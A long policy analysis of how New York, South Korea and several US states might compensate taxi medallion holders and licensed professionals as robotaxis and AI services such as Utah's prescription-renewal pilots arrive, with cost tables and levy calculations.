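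In September 2026, A Better Road Forward, a Waymo-funded group with a former city council speaker on its board, began campaigning for robotaxis in New York. No company then had approval for driverless service anywhere in the state (Jefferson 2026, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*). Tesla was driving its Cybercabs around the city that month with a person at the wheel. The city transportation department told Khalifeh that Tesla needed no permit because it was not testing an autonomous system (Khalifeh 2026, *Are Tesla’s Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*).

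### Waymo's $20 million

In late 2025 Waymo offered to set up a $20 million fund for displaced workers if the governor legalized robotaxis, according to a New York Times report cited by Vital City. If the fund were split equally among the city's 180,000 licensed drivers, each would receive a one-time payment of about $111.

A first fleet would not put all 180,000 licensed drivers out of work, so dividing the fund among all of them understates what each displaced driver could get. Waymo had about 3,000 cars nationwide in April 2026. If its first New York fleet displaced 5,000 drivers, each could get $4,000. But the fund was fixed, and Waymo's fleet would keep growing.

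The city had turned down a larger sum in 2018, when Uber, Lyft and a smaller rival, Via, offered $100 million over five years for struggling yellow cab drivers if the city council dropped a plan to freeze new app-car licenses. The council refused, according to *Uber, Lyft and Via Offered to Make a Fund for Taxi Drivers* (Fleishman, 2018), and passed the freeze.

Waymo made its offer to the governor, not to the drivers. At a meeting in March 2026, David Alexis, a former ride-hail driver, complained that there had been "no discussions around what happens to the drivers". Vital City argues that the mayor should publish his own terms instead of waiting for another private offer.

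### A medallion for every robotaxi

Vital City's terms would require each robotaxi to have an existing medallion, and the city would issue no new ones. A company running 500 robotaxis would have to buy or lease 500 medallions from their current holders at a negotiated price. The holders would get paid without a buyback, a levy or a vote on the city budget. Some people in South Korea also want to license robotaxis through existing holders.

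The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S2688* (2025), whose Assembly version is A.793, would bar any robotaxi from carrying paying passengers in New York City unless the taxi commission has licensed it as a taxicab. The city council's Int. 94 would require the commission to write rules on robotaxi licensing, safety, insurance and fares. It was still in committee in early December 2026, according to intro.nyc's *Licensing and use of autonomous vehicles as taxis* (2026).

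Medallion owners would be compensated only because the rule against issuing new medallions would make companies pay for existing ones. The Senate bill would require the commission to establish a license for using an autonomous vehicle as a taxicab, and the published summary of Int. 94 lists licensing without mentioning existing medallions. If the commission could create a separate robotaxi license, companies would have no reason to pay for a medallion.

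Medallion owners might at first earn little from leasing to robotaxi companies. About 3,196 medallions were in storage in September 2025 (AutoMarketplace, 2025, *NYC TLC Market Update*). That was more than enough for Waymo's entire national fleet, and an owner whose medallion earns nothing will accept a low lease payment. Owners have been returning cabs to service, so the surplus is shrinking. Once it is gone, a robotaxi company would have to outbid human drivers for each medallion.

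Vital City argues that payments would then be proportional to the displacement, because lease income would grow with the robotaxi fleet. This is true for owners who lease out their medallions, but the sale price reflects future rent, so it would jump as soon as the rule passed. If it doubled from $100,000 to $200,000, holders would together gain about $1.36 billion before the first robotaxi picked up a passenger.

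A medallion requirement would cap robotaxis at 13,587, the number of medallions, which is about a tenth of the more than 130,000 vehicles that the commission licenses. If companies wanted to run more robotaxis than that, passengers would pay higher fares and medallion owners would collect the difference. New York would be compensating owners for the old license rent by creating a new one, and anyone who bought a medallion at the higher price would be caught in Tullock's trap. A levy can end once it has raised enough, but a medallion requirement continues unless the law sets an end date. A ten-year requirement, for example, would give current owners some compensation without promising later buyers a permanent rent.

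Passengers in wheelchairs could also be worse off. A little over half of the active cabs in September 2025 were accessible. If their owners leased the medallions to robotaxi operators whose cars can't carry a wheelchair, the number of accessible cabs would fall, as it has in New South Wales.

### Who would collect the money

Marblegate owns more than 2,000 medallions, about one in seven. If the price doubled to $200,000, the fund would gain over $200 million and a driver with one medallion would gain $100,000. Many of the people who lost the most would gain nothing, because lenders have already taken their medallions. The Australian schemes also left out people who had lost their licenses, since they paid whoever still held one.

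Investors have noticed the possibility. An AutoMarketplace podcast discusses medallions as future robotaxi licenses, and the same publication reports that Marblegate has arranged $137 million in financing. Today's medallion price may already reflect hopes of robotaxi money. For example, buyers would pay $100,000 for a medallion worth $80,000 as an ordinary taxi license if they saw a 10% chance of its value rising to $280,000. Some of the compensation would then go to people who had bought medallions as a bet on receiving it.

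Vital City suggests giving owner-drivers priority. The city could let only them lease to robotaxi companies for the first few years, or limit how many medallions any one owner may lease. New South Wales set a limit of six Sydney plates per owner, and Adelaide paid the full amount for only one license. For a driver with a restructured loan, leasing would be more useful than selling. A sale at $100,000 would leave her about $59,000 in debt, while a lease at $1,234 a month would cover her payments and let her take other work.

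### Why app drivers would get nothing

Uber and Lyft provide about three quarters of the city's 856,000 daily taxi and for-hire trips, by Vital City's figures. If robotaxis took the same share of trips from every service, about three quarters of the lost trips would come from Uber and Lyft. Yet the payments would go to the owners of yellow cab medallions. Route Fifty reports that app drivers have raised this concern.

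For-hire drivers have a lot to lose from robotaxis. In the taxi commission's 2024 survey, 81% of them worked at least 32 hours a week and 80% had no other income. Some also hold app-car licenses, which became scarce after a freeze on new ones began in 2018. But these licenses, as Daus explains, are not property in the way medallions are, so a robotaxi company would have nothing to buy from the drivers.

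Vital City proposes a charge on each robotaxi ride to pay for a driver fund, and would give app drivers first chance at jobs in robotaxi depots. It concedes that those jobs won't be as pleasant as driving. Drivers in Atlanta have asked for a similar fund, paid for by 50 cents to $1 from every robotaxi ride, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026).

Even a $1 charge per ride would raise little at first. Waymo was aiming for a million paid rides a week across the United States by the end of 2026, according to Transport Topics' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion*. If New York alone had that many, the charge would raise $52 million a year, or $650 for each of 80,000 app drivers. The fund could pay each driver more if it covered only those who had lost work.

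### The Business Council's objections

The Business Council, which lobbies for employers across New York State, opposes the Senate bill. In *S.2688 Hoylman-Sigal / A.793 Lasher*, it reads the bill as giving robotaxi rights only to existing medallion holders and calls this a monopoly that would drive investment to other states and delay safer cars.

"Monopoly" is too strong a word, since thousands of owners would compete to lease their medallions and any company could rent one. The real problem is the limit on the number of robotaxis, which could lead to avoidable deaths as well as cost money. Researchers at Hunter College first reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than New York's for-hire vehicles, then withdrew the finding because of errors. Their corrected report found 87% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, according to Nessen (2026), in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats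 up after retracted Waymo report*. If the same is true on New York's streets, capping robotaxis at 13,587 would lead to avoidable injuries.

The council also objects that some of the gains would go to hedge funds that bought medallions at a discount, and that taxpayers have already helped many owners. The hedge fund objection is hard to answer without limits on who can lease. The taxpayer objection is weaker, because the 2021 relief went to people with debts they couldn't pay, and most of the debt reduction came from their lenders. The relief did not restore what they had paid for their medallions.

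Its best argument is that robotaxi companies had no part in the medallion crisis. By the time Waymo tested its first cars in New York, medallions had already lost about 90% of their peak value. A medallion requirement that pushed prices back toward $500,000 would make robotaxi passengers pay for damage that Uber, the lenders and the city did. But it is not unreasonable to charge robotaxi companies for the remaining $100,000 of a medallion's value, which their cars could wipe out.

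Congress could make the plan irrelevant by passing the SELF DRIVE Act, which would let companies deploy driverless cars over state and local objections once they had filed safety paperwork. The bill has been stalled since February 2026, and it isn't clear whether it would override the taxi commission's licensing powers. Vital City cites this risk as a reason to make a deal soon, while companies still need the city's permission. The risk also lowers what a medallion is worth to anyone buying it as a future robotaxi license.

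### What a full buyout would cost

The number of medallions is well established. In September 2025 there were 10,390 active cabs and 3,196 stored medallions, which add up to 13,586, one short of the official total. The price is less certain. The head of the taxi commission gave a range of $90,000 to $200,000 in February 2025, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Current medallion values and TLC's role in the market* (2025). The market was at least fairly active, though, with 1,003 transfers in 2024.

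| Price per medallion | Cost of all 13,587 |
|---|---|
| $90,000 | $1.22 billion |
| $100,000 | $1.36 billion |
| $115,000 | $1.56 billion |
| $200,000 | $2.72 billion |

The central estimate of the cost is $1.36 billion, about one and a half times what the city earned from selling medallions and taxing their sale. The cost would probably rise once the city announced the plan, because owners would hold out for a higher price, as owners did in Sydney. The city could limit this by basing the price on sales made before the announcement.

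A charge on robotaxi rides alone couldn't pay for it yet. A $1 charge on a million rides a week would raise $52 million a year, but if the city borrowed $1.36 billion at 5%, the first year's interest would be $68 million. The debt would grow until there were many more robotaxis. A $1 charge on every taxi and for-hire trip, as in New South Wales, would raise about $312 million a year and pay off the debt in around five years. But yellow cab passengers already pay a $1 surcharge for accessible taxis and 50 cents for public transit.

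A buyout at $100,000 per medallion would leave many indebted drivers still owing money, since most of them owe more than that. Buying every medallion also would not let robotaxis into the city, because state law requires a human driver in the car. The legislature could drop that rule without changing the medallion system. The purpose of a buyout would therefore be fairness or political support, and it would leave out more than 80,000 app drivers.

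### The carriage-horse medallions

New York is planning a buyback for a much smaller trade, horse carriages. The city council voted in autumn 2026 to close the industry by June 2028, after a runaway carriage horse threw a teenage tourist, who died. In November Mamdani outlined help for its 200 drivers and stable hands, including job training, tuition assistance and city-facilitated buybacks of carriage medallions, according to *Mamdani's plan to wind down carriage horse industry takes shape* (Kriegstein, 2026). A full plan is due by April 2027.

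John Samuelsen, president of the Transport Workers Union, doubts that the city will pay. He said the proposals could "quickly be abandoned" if the city ran short of money, and that the union still planned to challenge the law in federal court. His worry is the one Munger described, that people who lose a privilege have little left to bargain with. The council passed the ban before the city had settled what it would pay, whereas New South Wales canceled taxi plates and provided for payments in the same act.

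Samuelsen's union is also fighting robotaxis, so how the city treats carriage owners may affect whether taxi drivers believe any promise made to them. The medallion requirement has the advantage that a company would have to pay a medallion's owner before putting a robotaxi on the road, so the owner wouldn't have to rely on a later city budget.

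## South Korea's plan to buy taxi licenses before robotaxis arrive

In September 2025 South Korea's central bank, the Bank of Korea, proposed buying taxi licenses and canceling them to make room for robotaxis. A Seoul license still sold for about 106 million won (roughly $75,000) in July 2024, and the city had only 19 robotaxis in October 2026, so Korea could pay holders before AI costs them much. Sydney and New York helped taxi owners only after ride-hailing had destroyed most of the value of a license. But the Bank of Korea can only advise, and in December 2026 the government was still looking for agreement on what to do.

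### How Korean licenses kept their value

Owner-drivers in Korea hold personal licenses, which they can sell. Taxi companies hold the rest and hire drivers. Of Seoul's 71,686 taxi licenses in July 2024, 49,083 were personal, according to an article in The Korea Times by Robert Atkinson and Kim Se-jin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank. They put the average price of a personal license at 106.23 million won. A national system has limited the number of taxis since 2004, so these are quota licenses.

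The average personal-taxi driver in Seoul was 64.6 years old, and about half of drivers were 65 or over. Many owners are probably counting on selling their licenses to fund their retirement, as taxi owners in Sydney and Quebec were.

The licenses are still valuable partly because Korea stopped the services that would have competed with taxis. Korean law bars car rental companies from carrying paying passengers, which forced Uber to end its early service. But rental companies could supply a driver to anyone who rented an 11-seat van, and an app called Tada used this exception to run what was effectively a van taxi service, as the law firm Shin & Kim explains. In March 2020 the National Assembly narrowed the exception to certain tourist trips, according to Park's *Let's Find Solutions to Taxi Issues from Within the Taxi Industry*. Tada stopped its van service on April 11, although the new rule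 would not take effect for more than a year.

Taxi drivers had already fought a carpool service from Kakao, a Korean technology company. After two drivers killed themselves in protest, the government and the National Assembly set up talks that led to an agreement, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Franchise Taxi Activation' to Solve Taxi Problems*.

The 2020 law also gave app companies a legal way to carry passengers without taxi licenses. They need permission from the land ministry, must typically run at least 30 vehicles, and must pay contributions that the government can use to reduce the number of taxis. Korea therefore already has a kind of transition levy, but Atkinson and Kim argue that it raises too little because the entry rules are so strict.

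Because the price of Seoul's taxi licenses never collapsed as it did in Sydney and New York, a payment at the 2024 price would mostly compensate owners for what they could lose to robotaxis, rather than for earlier losses to ride-hailing. Keeping Uber and Tada out hurt passengers, who had fewer services to choose from.

### What the Bank of Korea proposed

Noh Jin-Young and three colleagues at the Bank of Korea set out the plan in a report, *The Era of Autonomous Driving*, published on September 2, 2025. They worried that Korea would end up putting foreign software in its own cars. American and Chinese technology companies had each invested more than 14 trillion won in robotaxis, while Korean companies could barely test theirs, according to Asia Business Daily's *Autonomous Taxis Blocked by Regulations, Lagging Far Behind US and China*.

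The Bank wants to make it easier for robotaxis to enter the market. When the ministry decides how many vehicles app companies may run, it must consider how far the number of taxis has fallen. Noh suggested dropping this requirement or giving it less weight. Another option is to define robotaxis legally as a separate business, outside the taxi quota.

A new Taxi Development Fund would compensate owners by buying their licenses at a price they accept, then canceling the licenses. Korean cities already run voluntary buybacks, and recent ones paid roughly 95 to 110 million won per license, close to the market price in Seoul. But they bought few licenses because they ran short of money. Noh expects the fund to have more to spend once robotaxis arrive and app companies, which contribute to it, have a larger share of a growing market.

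Noh wants the fund to buy licenses before robotaxis arrive, to make room for them, but the companies that are supposed to pay for this will have little revenue until they are carrying passengers. Someone would have to lend the fund money at the start, as a French state bank did for the avoués.

Changing the entry rule would also help the fund buy at a reasonable price, because owners could no longer delay robotaxis by refusing to sell.

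The Bank would start in small and medium-sized cities, because of their public transport, their conditions for testing and the size of the fund, and then expand nationwide. Starting in a small city would be a cheap way to find out whether owners will sell. In a city with 1,000 personal licenses at 100 million won each, buying them all would cost 100 billion won. But if the first city paid generously, the price of Seoul licenses would rise, because buyers would expect the same offer there.

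### Cheap shares in robotaxi companies

The Bank also suggested letting taxi drivers buy shares in robotaxi companies at a low price. Noh reasoned that if the government helps Korean companies develop robotaxis, those companies should share their profits with the people who lose from the change. He would wait until the companies are profitable, which could take years.

Shares have an advantage over cash because they gain value if robotaxis succeed, which is when a taxi license loses value. They give a driver who still holds a license some insurance, but only if she owns shares in the company that wins. If Waymo or China's Baidu took over the Korean market, a driver with shares in a Korean company could lose the value of both her license and her shares.

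The shares would also have to be very cheap or very numerous to replace a cash payment. Suppose a robotaxi company worth 1 trillion won sells a tenth of its shares to 7,000 drivers at half price. The drivers pay 50 billion won for shares worth 100 billion, so each gains about 7.1 million won, less than 7% of the price of a Seoul license. To gain the full price of a license at the same discount, a driver would have to spend 106 million won on shares worth 212 million. The Bank treats the shares as an addition to the buyback.

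They also suit young drivers better than old ones. If the companies took ten years to become profitable, the average owner would be almost 75 before she could buy any shares. Drivers who owned part of one Korean company would also have a reason to lobby against its rivals, so Korea could end up protecting a robotaxi company instead of taxis. Giving drivers a stake in a fund that holds shares in several companies, including foreign ones, would reduce that problem and spread their risk.

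### What a buyback in Seoul would cost

The Bank estimated that 7,000 robotaxis in Seoul, equal to about a tenth of the city's taxis, would be worth an extra 160 billion won a year to passengers. The table shows the cost of buying 7,000 licenses, or all of the city's personal licenses, at three prices. The lowest and highest are prices that cities paid in recent buybacks.

| Price per license | 7,000 licenses | All 49,083 personal licenses |
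|---|---|---|
| 95 million won | 665 billion won | 4.66 trillion won |
| 106.23 million won | 744 billion won | 5.21 trillion won |
| 110 million won | 770 billion won | 5.40 trillion won |

At the 2024 market price, 7,000 licenses would cost 744 billion won (about $530 million), which equals 4.6 years of the benefit to passengers at 160 billion won a year. This is the total if the fund buys one license for each robotaxi and the announcement doesn't push up prices, though it probably would. The benefit might also fall below 160 billion won once 7,000 ordinary taxis have left. If the Bank's estimate is for robotaxis added to the existing fleet, the benefit would be smaller, because passengers would get better taxis but not more of them.

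The 744 billion won would only change hands, while the 160 billion won is a real gain to the country. The fund can't spend that gain, which consists of things like shorter waits and better rides, so it has to turn part of it into cash with a levy.

If the fund borrows the 744 billion won at 5% and repays it over 20 years, it will need about 60 billion won a year, or 8.5 million won from each robotaxi. At 20 paid rides a day, the levy would be about 1,170 won a ride. Passengers would notice that charge, since robotaxi fares in Seoul start at 4,800 won, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul doubles late-night autonomous taxi fleet in Gangnam* (2026). But the Bank's estimate implies a benefit of about 23 million won a year for each robotaxi, so passengers would keep more than 60% of it. If each robotaxi made only ten paid rides a day, the levy per ride would have to double.

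Buying every personal license is much harder to justify with so few robotaxis. Interest alone on the 5.21 trillion won buyout would be about 261 billion won a year, well above the 160 billion won that passengers would gain from 7,000 robotaxis. If the benefit grew in proportion to the fleet, Seoul would need about 11,400 robotaxis to match the interest. The true number is probably higher, because the first robotaxis would help most by serving the places and hours with the worst shortages. The full buyout would also leave out Seoul's other 22,603 licenses and the people who drive for taxi companies.

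Buying only 7,000 licenses could be unfair, because the owners who sell get the full price while the other 42,000 keep licenses that may lose value as robotaxis spread. If the fund divided the 744 billion won equally among all personal license holders, each would get about 15 million won, or 14% of the price. The partial buyout makes more sense if the fund keeps buying as robotaxis increase, so that owners who don't sell in the first year can sell later at a similar price.

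### Waiting for drivers to retire

The government can't save the money just by waiting for drivers to retire, even though half of them are 65 or older. A retiring owner sells the license to another driver, so the number of taxis stays the same. Waiting would reduce the number only if the state banned sales, as Quebec did in 2019, and a ban would take away most of what an older owner has.

By the formula from the beginning, a license worth 106.23 million won earns a rent of 5.3 million won a year at a 5% return. If the state lets owners keep driving but forbids them to sell, an owner who retires in five years collects rent with a present value of 23 million won and loses the other 78% of the license's value. An owner who retires in 20 years loses only 38%. The policy is therefore hardest on the oldest drivers, even though it forces nobody to stop working.

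Doing nothing would also hurt retiring owners, although more slowly. If buyers expected robotaxis to wipe out the rent in ten years, a license's price would immediately fall to about 41 million won. An owner who waited five years to sell would then get 23 million won.

The government could instead buy licenses as their owners retire. If half of Seoul's personal license owners are 65 or over, that is about 24,700 people. If they retired at an even pace over ten years, the fund would spend about 262 billion won a year to buy almost 2,500 licenses, and would reach 7,000 in less than three years. The price per license would be no lower, but the fund would need less money at any one time and wouldn't have to persuade people to stop working early.

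The plan depends on offering retiring owners at least what another driver would pay. Jeonbuk, Suwon, Chuncheon and Jeju recently announced plans to buy back licenses because there are too many taxis and owner-drivers earn little more than 100,000 won a day. The payments are below the market price and owners are free to refuse, so it is unclear how many will take part, according to 서울신문's *온종일 일해도 10만원 턱걸이…택시 감차 나선 지자체, 업계는 시큰둥* (2026).

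Delay also hurts passengers once companies are ready to run robotaxis in large numbers. Delaying the purchase of 7,000 licenses by a year saves about 37 billion won in interest, but passengers lose up to 160 billion won if robotaxis have to wait for the purchase. For now, the technology is a bigger obstacle than the licenses. Noh worried that Korean companies would fall further behind, and 국토교통부's *자율주행 실증도시 추진방안* (2026), the land ministry's plan for a test city, also concluded that Korea had been late to switch its self-driving technology to AI.

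An official of the National Taxi Labor Union Federation told Jung (2026), in *Bus, taxi workers feel vulnerable over self-driving future*, that drivers had not yet strongly opposed robotaxis partly because "many think they can work a few more years and then retire." Employed drivers can retire without selling a license, but owners who plan to fund their retirement by selling their licenses need buyers.

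### Opening the market with a transition fund

The think tank ITIF would also use a fund to retire licenses, but it puts more weight on opening the market. The land ministry now judges each application partly by its likely effect on taxis. ITIF's *Korea Needs to Fix Mobility Market Before Robotaxis Arrive* calls for fixed rules on safety, insurance and operations, and for licensing robotaxis by how well and how safely they perform. The contributions app companies already pay would go into a larger transition fund for owners who choose to give up their licenses.

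Atkinson and Kim cite the New South Wales levy as a model, along with Massachusetts, where ride-hailing companies pay a charge on each trip that helps modernize taxi services. They argue that a government can compensate existing owners without freezing the market to protect them.

How well the plan would protect owners depends on the price the fund pays. If robotaxis can enter whether or not anyone sells, licenses will lose value, and a fund that pays the market price at the time of sale will give late sellers very little. If the fund guarantees the 2024 price instead, most owners will want to sell as soon as the market drops below it, and the fund could suddenly owe trillions of won. Limiting how many licenses the fund buys each year would control the cost of a guarantee, but some owners would have to wait, as they do in South Australia.

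### Running robotaxis on existing licenses

South Korea's taxi companies would rather take part in the robotaxi business than sell their licenses. At a forum in Seoul on December 2, 2026, Lee Yang-deok of their national federation proposed changing the law so that robotaxis run on taxi licenses. The cap on taxis would stay, and the government could grant additional permits to operators that meet technical and infrastructure requirements. He said technology companies should work with the taxi trade, not displace it (정, 2026, *택시업계 "자율주행 택시도 기존 면허 기반으로" 공론화*).

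Like the New York bills that would tie robotaxis to medallions, this plan could compensate license holders without a public fund. A robotaxi company that leased a Seoul license for 5% of its price a year would pay 5.3 million won annually. Buying the license over 20 years would take 8.5 million won a year, but the lease payments would continue after those 20 years.

The federation's members might even end up richer, because a taxi company that runs a car without a driver keeps its license and no longer pays wages. The driver loses a job and has no license to lease.

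For a survey presented at the forum, researchers questioned 312 drivers and people at 75 taxi companies between May 19 and June 12, 2026. Of the companies, 77% viewed robotaxis positively, hoping they would solve problems with labor costs and hiring. Of the drivers, 54% opposed introducing robotaxis and 72% saw a serious threat to jobs. The survey covered only the company side of the trade, and it does not show how many drivers would accept robotaxis in return for compensation.

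Hwang Soon-cheon, a research professor at the University of Seoul who presented the results, contrasted the United States, where Waymo buys no taxi licenses, with Japan, where taxi operators hold the license and are responsible for the service. Korean law does not yet allow anyone to run a robotaxi under a taxi license, so he suggested bringing robotaxis into the existing system first and letting more kinds of companies take part later. This order risks giving license holders even more reason to oppose the second step once they earn money from robotaxis.

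The land ministry did not commit itself. Kim Nam-gyun, who heads its transport services policy division, said that relying on existing licenses would make use of what the taxi trade already has, but could keep new companies out and raise costs for technology companies. He also pointed out that nobody was taking part on behalf of owner-drivers, who run about 160,000 of Korea's 250,000 taxis. He said that, for now, agreeing on a direction was important as well as moving quickly.

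The owner-drivers have a plan of their own. In April 2026 their national association signed an agreement with Hyundai Motor, the self-driving company Autonomous A2Z and several others to design a license-based system for sharing revenue and compensating owners. The aim is for owners to keep earning money once cars drive themselves, according to Asia Business Daily's *Humax Mobility to Serve as 'Infrastructure Hub' in the Autonomous Driving Era*, which reports one partner's announcement. For a 65-year-old owner, that could mean leasing out the license instead of selling it.

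The owners' and companies' plans both keep licenses valuable, but the two groups would compete for the same robotaxis. If Seoul allowed 7,000 robotaxis and each needed a license, the companies' 22,603 licenses would be more than enough, and the owner-drivers might get nothing. The government would have to decide how many robotaxis each group could run. The Bank's fund avoids that dispute because it pays people to leave the trade.

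### Paid robotaxis in Gwangju from 2028

The government has set dates for robotaxis without settling what license holders will get. In November 2025 it announced a plan to commercialize Level 4 cars, which drive without human help under set conditions, by 2027. Financial News' *Full-scale Launch of 'Level 4' Self-Driving in 2027* (2025) reported that the plan reflected demands from the taxi sector, among others. In October 2026 the government said it aimed to have paid driverless taxis in Gwangju, a city in the southwest, from 2028. The taxi trade's role there is still undecided, according to 이데일리's *운전기사 없는 택시…2028년 광주서 유료 운행 추진* (2026).

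Under this plan, companies will put more than 3,000 self-driving cars into test cities from 2027. The government will also create a new kind of business, the autonomous driving service operator, which watches the cars remotely, sends staff to accidents and looks after passengers' safety. The government will try this out in Gwangju and prepare measures to help robotaxis and the taxi trade coexist (박, 2026, *무인 로보택시 상용화 속도…내년 실증차 3000대 투입*).

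The new operator category could follow the Bank's suggestion to treat robotaxis as a separate business. Whether this helps or hurts license holders depends on the conditions attached. If operators must pay a contribution for every ride, Gwangju will have money for a buyback from the first paid trip. If operators need existing taxi licenses, the city will be trying the taxi companies' plan instead.

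The government plans to have the licensing rules for operators ready in 2027, a year before the paid service begins. A levy would be easiest to set then, because companies could still account for it when deciding how many cars to buy and what fares to charge. That is also the time to set a date and a price for any license buyback, while people still buy licenses mainly to earn a living rather than to collect from the fund.

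## Law and medicine, where licenses have no market price

The Bank of Korea's fund could use the price drivers pay each other for a taxi license as a starting point for compensation. A government can't do the same for lawyers and doctors, because they can't sell their licenses. AI has also done less damage to the value of these licenses so far. By late 2026, Utah was letting AI do small parts of a doctor's work, and people were using chatbots for legal help without any state's permission.

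### AI prescriptions in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions for $4 through an AI service called Doctronic. It covers about 190 medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the AI can renew only what a licensed professional has already prescribed, and it can't renew controlled drugs.

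Utah allowed this through a regulatory sandbox, a program in which officials waive certain laws so that a company can test a product. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* reports that officials made exceptions for Doctronic to laws on professional licensing, scope of practice and telehealth prescribing. Doctors' licenses are still valid, but doctors now have one more competitor.

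The doctors had no veto over the program. Alan Smith, who heads Utah's medical licensing board, said he and his colleagues learned of it from the news. Eleven board members then asked the state to halt it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that it looked forward to involving the board more in vetting and oversight.

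So far the program has taken very little work from doctors. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). If a doctor needs five minutes for each renewal, 600 would take 50 hours, or little more than a week's work.

The program also gives doctors some work. Doctronic's physicians have to approve the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the AI sends them to a pharmacy, and review the next 1,000 afterward. After that, the AI works alone and passes a case to a clinician when its rules require it. In the first five months it recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The company has since reported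 97% agreement, although both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals with safety concerns.

In October Utah went further and let the company Nolla Health use AI to issue first-time prescriptions for acne creams. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports a price of $4.99 a month and a shrinking role for doctors. Two physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For up to 500 more, one physician reviews each case afterward. From then on, a physician checks a 10% sample each month, plus any case with a side effect.

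Both programs are experiments, and the acne pilot ends in October 2027. A state sandbox also can't waive federal law. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the law professor Sara Gerke asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal approval. Bills in Iowa and Idaho to formally license AI medical services would threaten doctors' license rent more than either pilot does.

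### Legal advice without a lawyer

States forbid practicing law without a license, which usually includes giving legal advice or drafting legal documents for someone else. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, pointed out in Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025) that ChatGPT will write a contract for anyone who asks. An unlicensed person who did that might get a cease-and-desist letter. With a chatbot, she said, it is hard to know whether to pursue the user or the company.

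In 2020 Utah's highest court set up a sandbox for new kinds of legal business, but it produced no service with little or no lawyer involvement. AI that could handle complex legal tasks arrived around 2025 and went straight to consumers, according to an August 2026 draft report by a working group of the Utah Supreme Court. The group says people who represent themselves in court consistently use chatbots for legal advice and to draft filings. It thinks this would probably count as unauthorized practice of law, but prosecutions are rare across the country.

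Colorado has turned that tolerance into a policy. In September 2025, the office that regulates its lawyers said it would not prosecute developers of legal-help tools that meet certain conditions. The developers must be supervised by lawyers and must tell users that they are not lawyers themselves. The policy ends after three years, according to EDRM's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law*. The Utah group would go further and exempt from the rule software that carries particular disclaimers.

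If Utah adopts the exemption, its lawyers will be able to point to the date when the state let AI compete with them. They would have difficulty blaming the state for clients they lost before then, and suing AI companies hasn't been easy either. When the law firm MillerKing sued DoNotPay, which sold automated legal help, the court dismissed the case because the firm lacked standing, meaning it had not shown an injury of its own.

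A lawyer's license still covers services that a chatbot can't provide, such as representing a client in court. A lawyer's clients also get attorney-client privilege, which keeps their conversations with the lawyer out of evidence. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal court held that a conversation with the chatbot Claude has no such protection, because Claude is not an attorney.

### Work that Illinois reserves for people

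Illinois, by contrast, passed a law in 2025 that allows only licensed therapists to provide therapy. The law limits how they may use AI and carries fines of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* (2025). Oregon restricted the use of AI to replace nurses the same year. But few such bills became law, and governors vetoed some that legislatures passed, including California and Colorado bills to require human drivers in commercial delivery vehicles.

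The Illinois law may protect therapists' license rent at almost no cost to the state budget, because clients pay that rent. How well the law works depends on whether the state can tell therapy from ordinary conversation. Someone who describes a panic attack to a general chatbot may get much the same help from a product that isn't sold as therapy.

A ban can also hurt customers without helping license holders. The Utah group heard that proposed New York limits on AI-generated professional advice could shut down Depositron, a tool that helps tenants recover security deposits. A tenant who is owed $1,500 is unlikely to hire a lawyer at $500 an hour, so closing the tool would bring lawyers little new business.

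### Little sign of lost income so far

The R Street Institute describes AI's overall effect on the labor market as modest so far. Studies have found gains in jobs and pay where AI helps people do their work, and some displacement where AI can do the work itself, which one study linked to fewer openings for entry-level workers. These findings cover workers in general, so lawyers or doctors may have fared differently.

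Statistics on layoffs would probably miss the first losses in these professions. Ashley Nunes, a researcher at Harvard Law School, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Poses Job Threats While State Lawmakers Move With Caution* (2024) that counts of lost jobs don't capture people who keep their jobs but lose some of their work and pay. A lawyer with her own practice who loses half her work on simple wills to chatbots still has a job, and no employer will report her loss.

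AI may also raise some license holders' incomes. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, imagines each doctor managing thousands more patients because AI handles the routine tasks. If the law still requires a doctor's supervision, the doctors who provide it could earn more than they do now.

Superlegal (2026) reviews business contracts with AI for as little as $117, and a licensed attorney signs off on each one. Suppose a lawyer used to spend three hours on a contract and now needs 15 minutes to check the AI's work. At four contracts an hour, she brings in $468 an hour, which she has to share with the company. That is close to the $500 the company says lawyers usually charge. But the same number of contracts now takes only a twelfth of the lawyers' time. Unless the lower price attracts many more contracts, a few lawyers will do well and the others will need different work.

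Taxi licenses lose value at roughly the same rate for every owner, so a city can pay all owners the same amount. But a flat payment to lawyers would also go to those whose earnings are rising because of AI.

### Estimating what a license adds to pay

Economists who study pay call license rent the license premium. Estimating it by comparing licensed workers with unlicensed workers of the same age and education may overstate the premium, because people who pass a hard examination may be more able or more determined than people who don't, and might have earned more anyway.

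Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, compared how workers in the same occupation fare in states that license it and states that don't. This reduced the problem of comparing different kinds of people. They found that licensing raises wages by about 15% and cuts employment in the occupation by about 29%.

This method can't give a figure for lawyers or doctors, because every state licenses them and there is no unlicensed state to compare. Their premium could be well above 15%, since the training is so long, or below it, since clients might still pay heavily for a good surgeon if anyone could practice. A government that paid lawyers 15% of their income would be using an estimate from other occupations.

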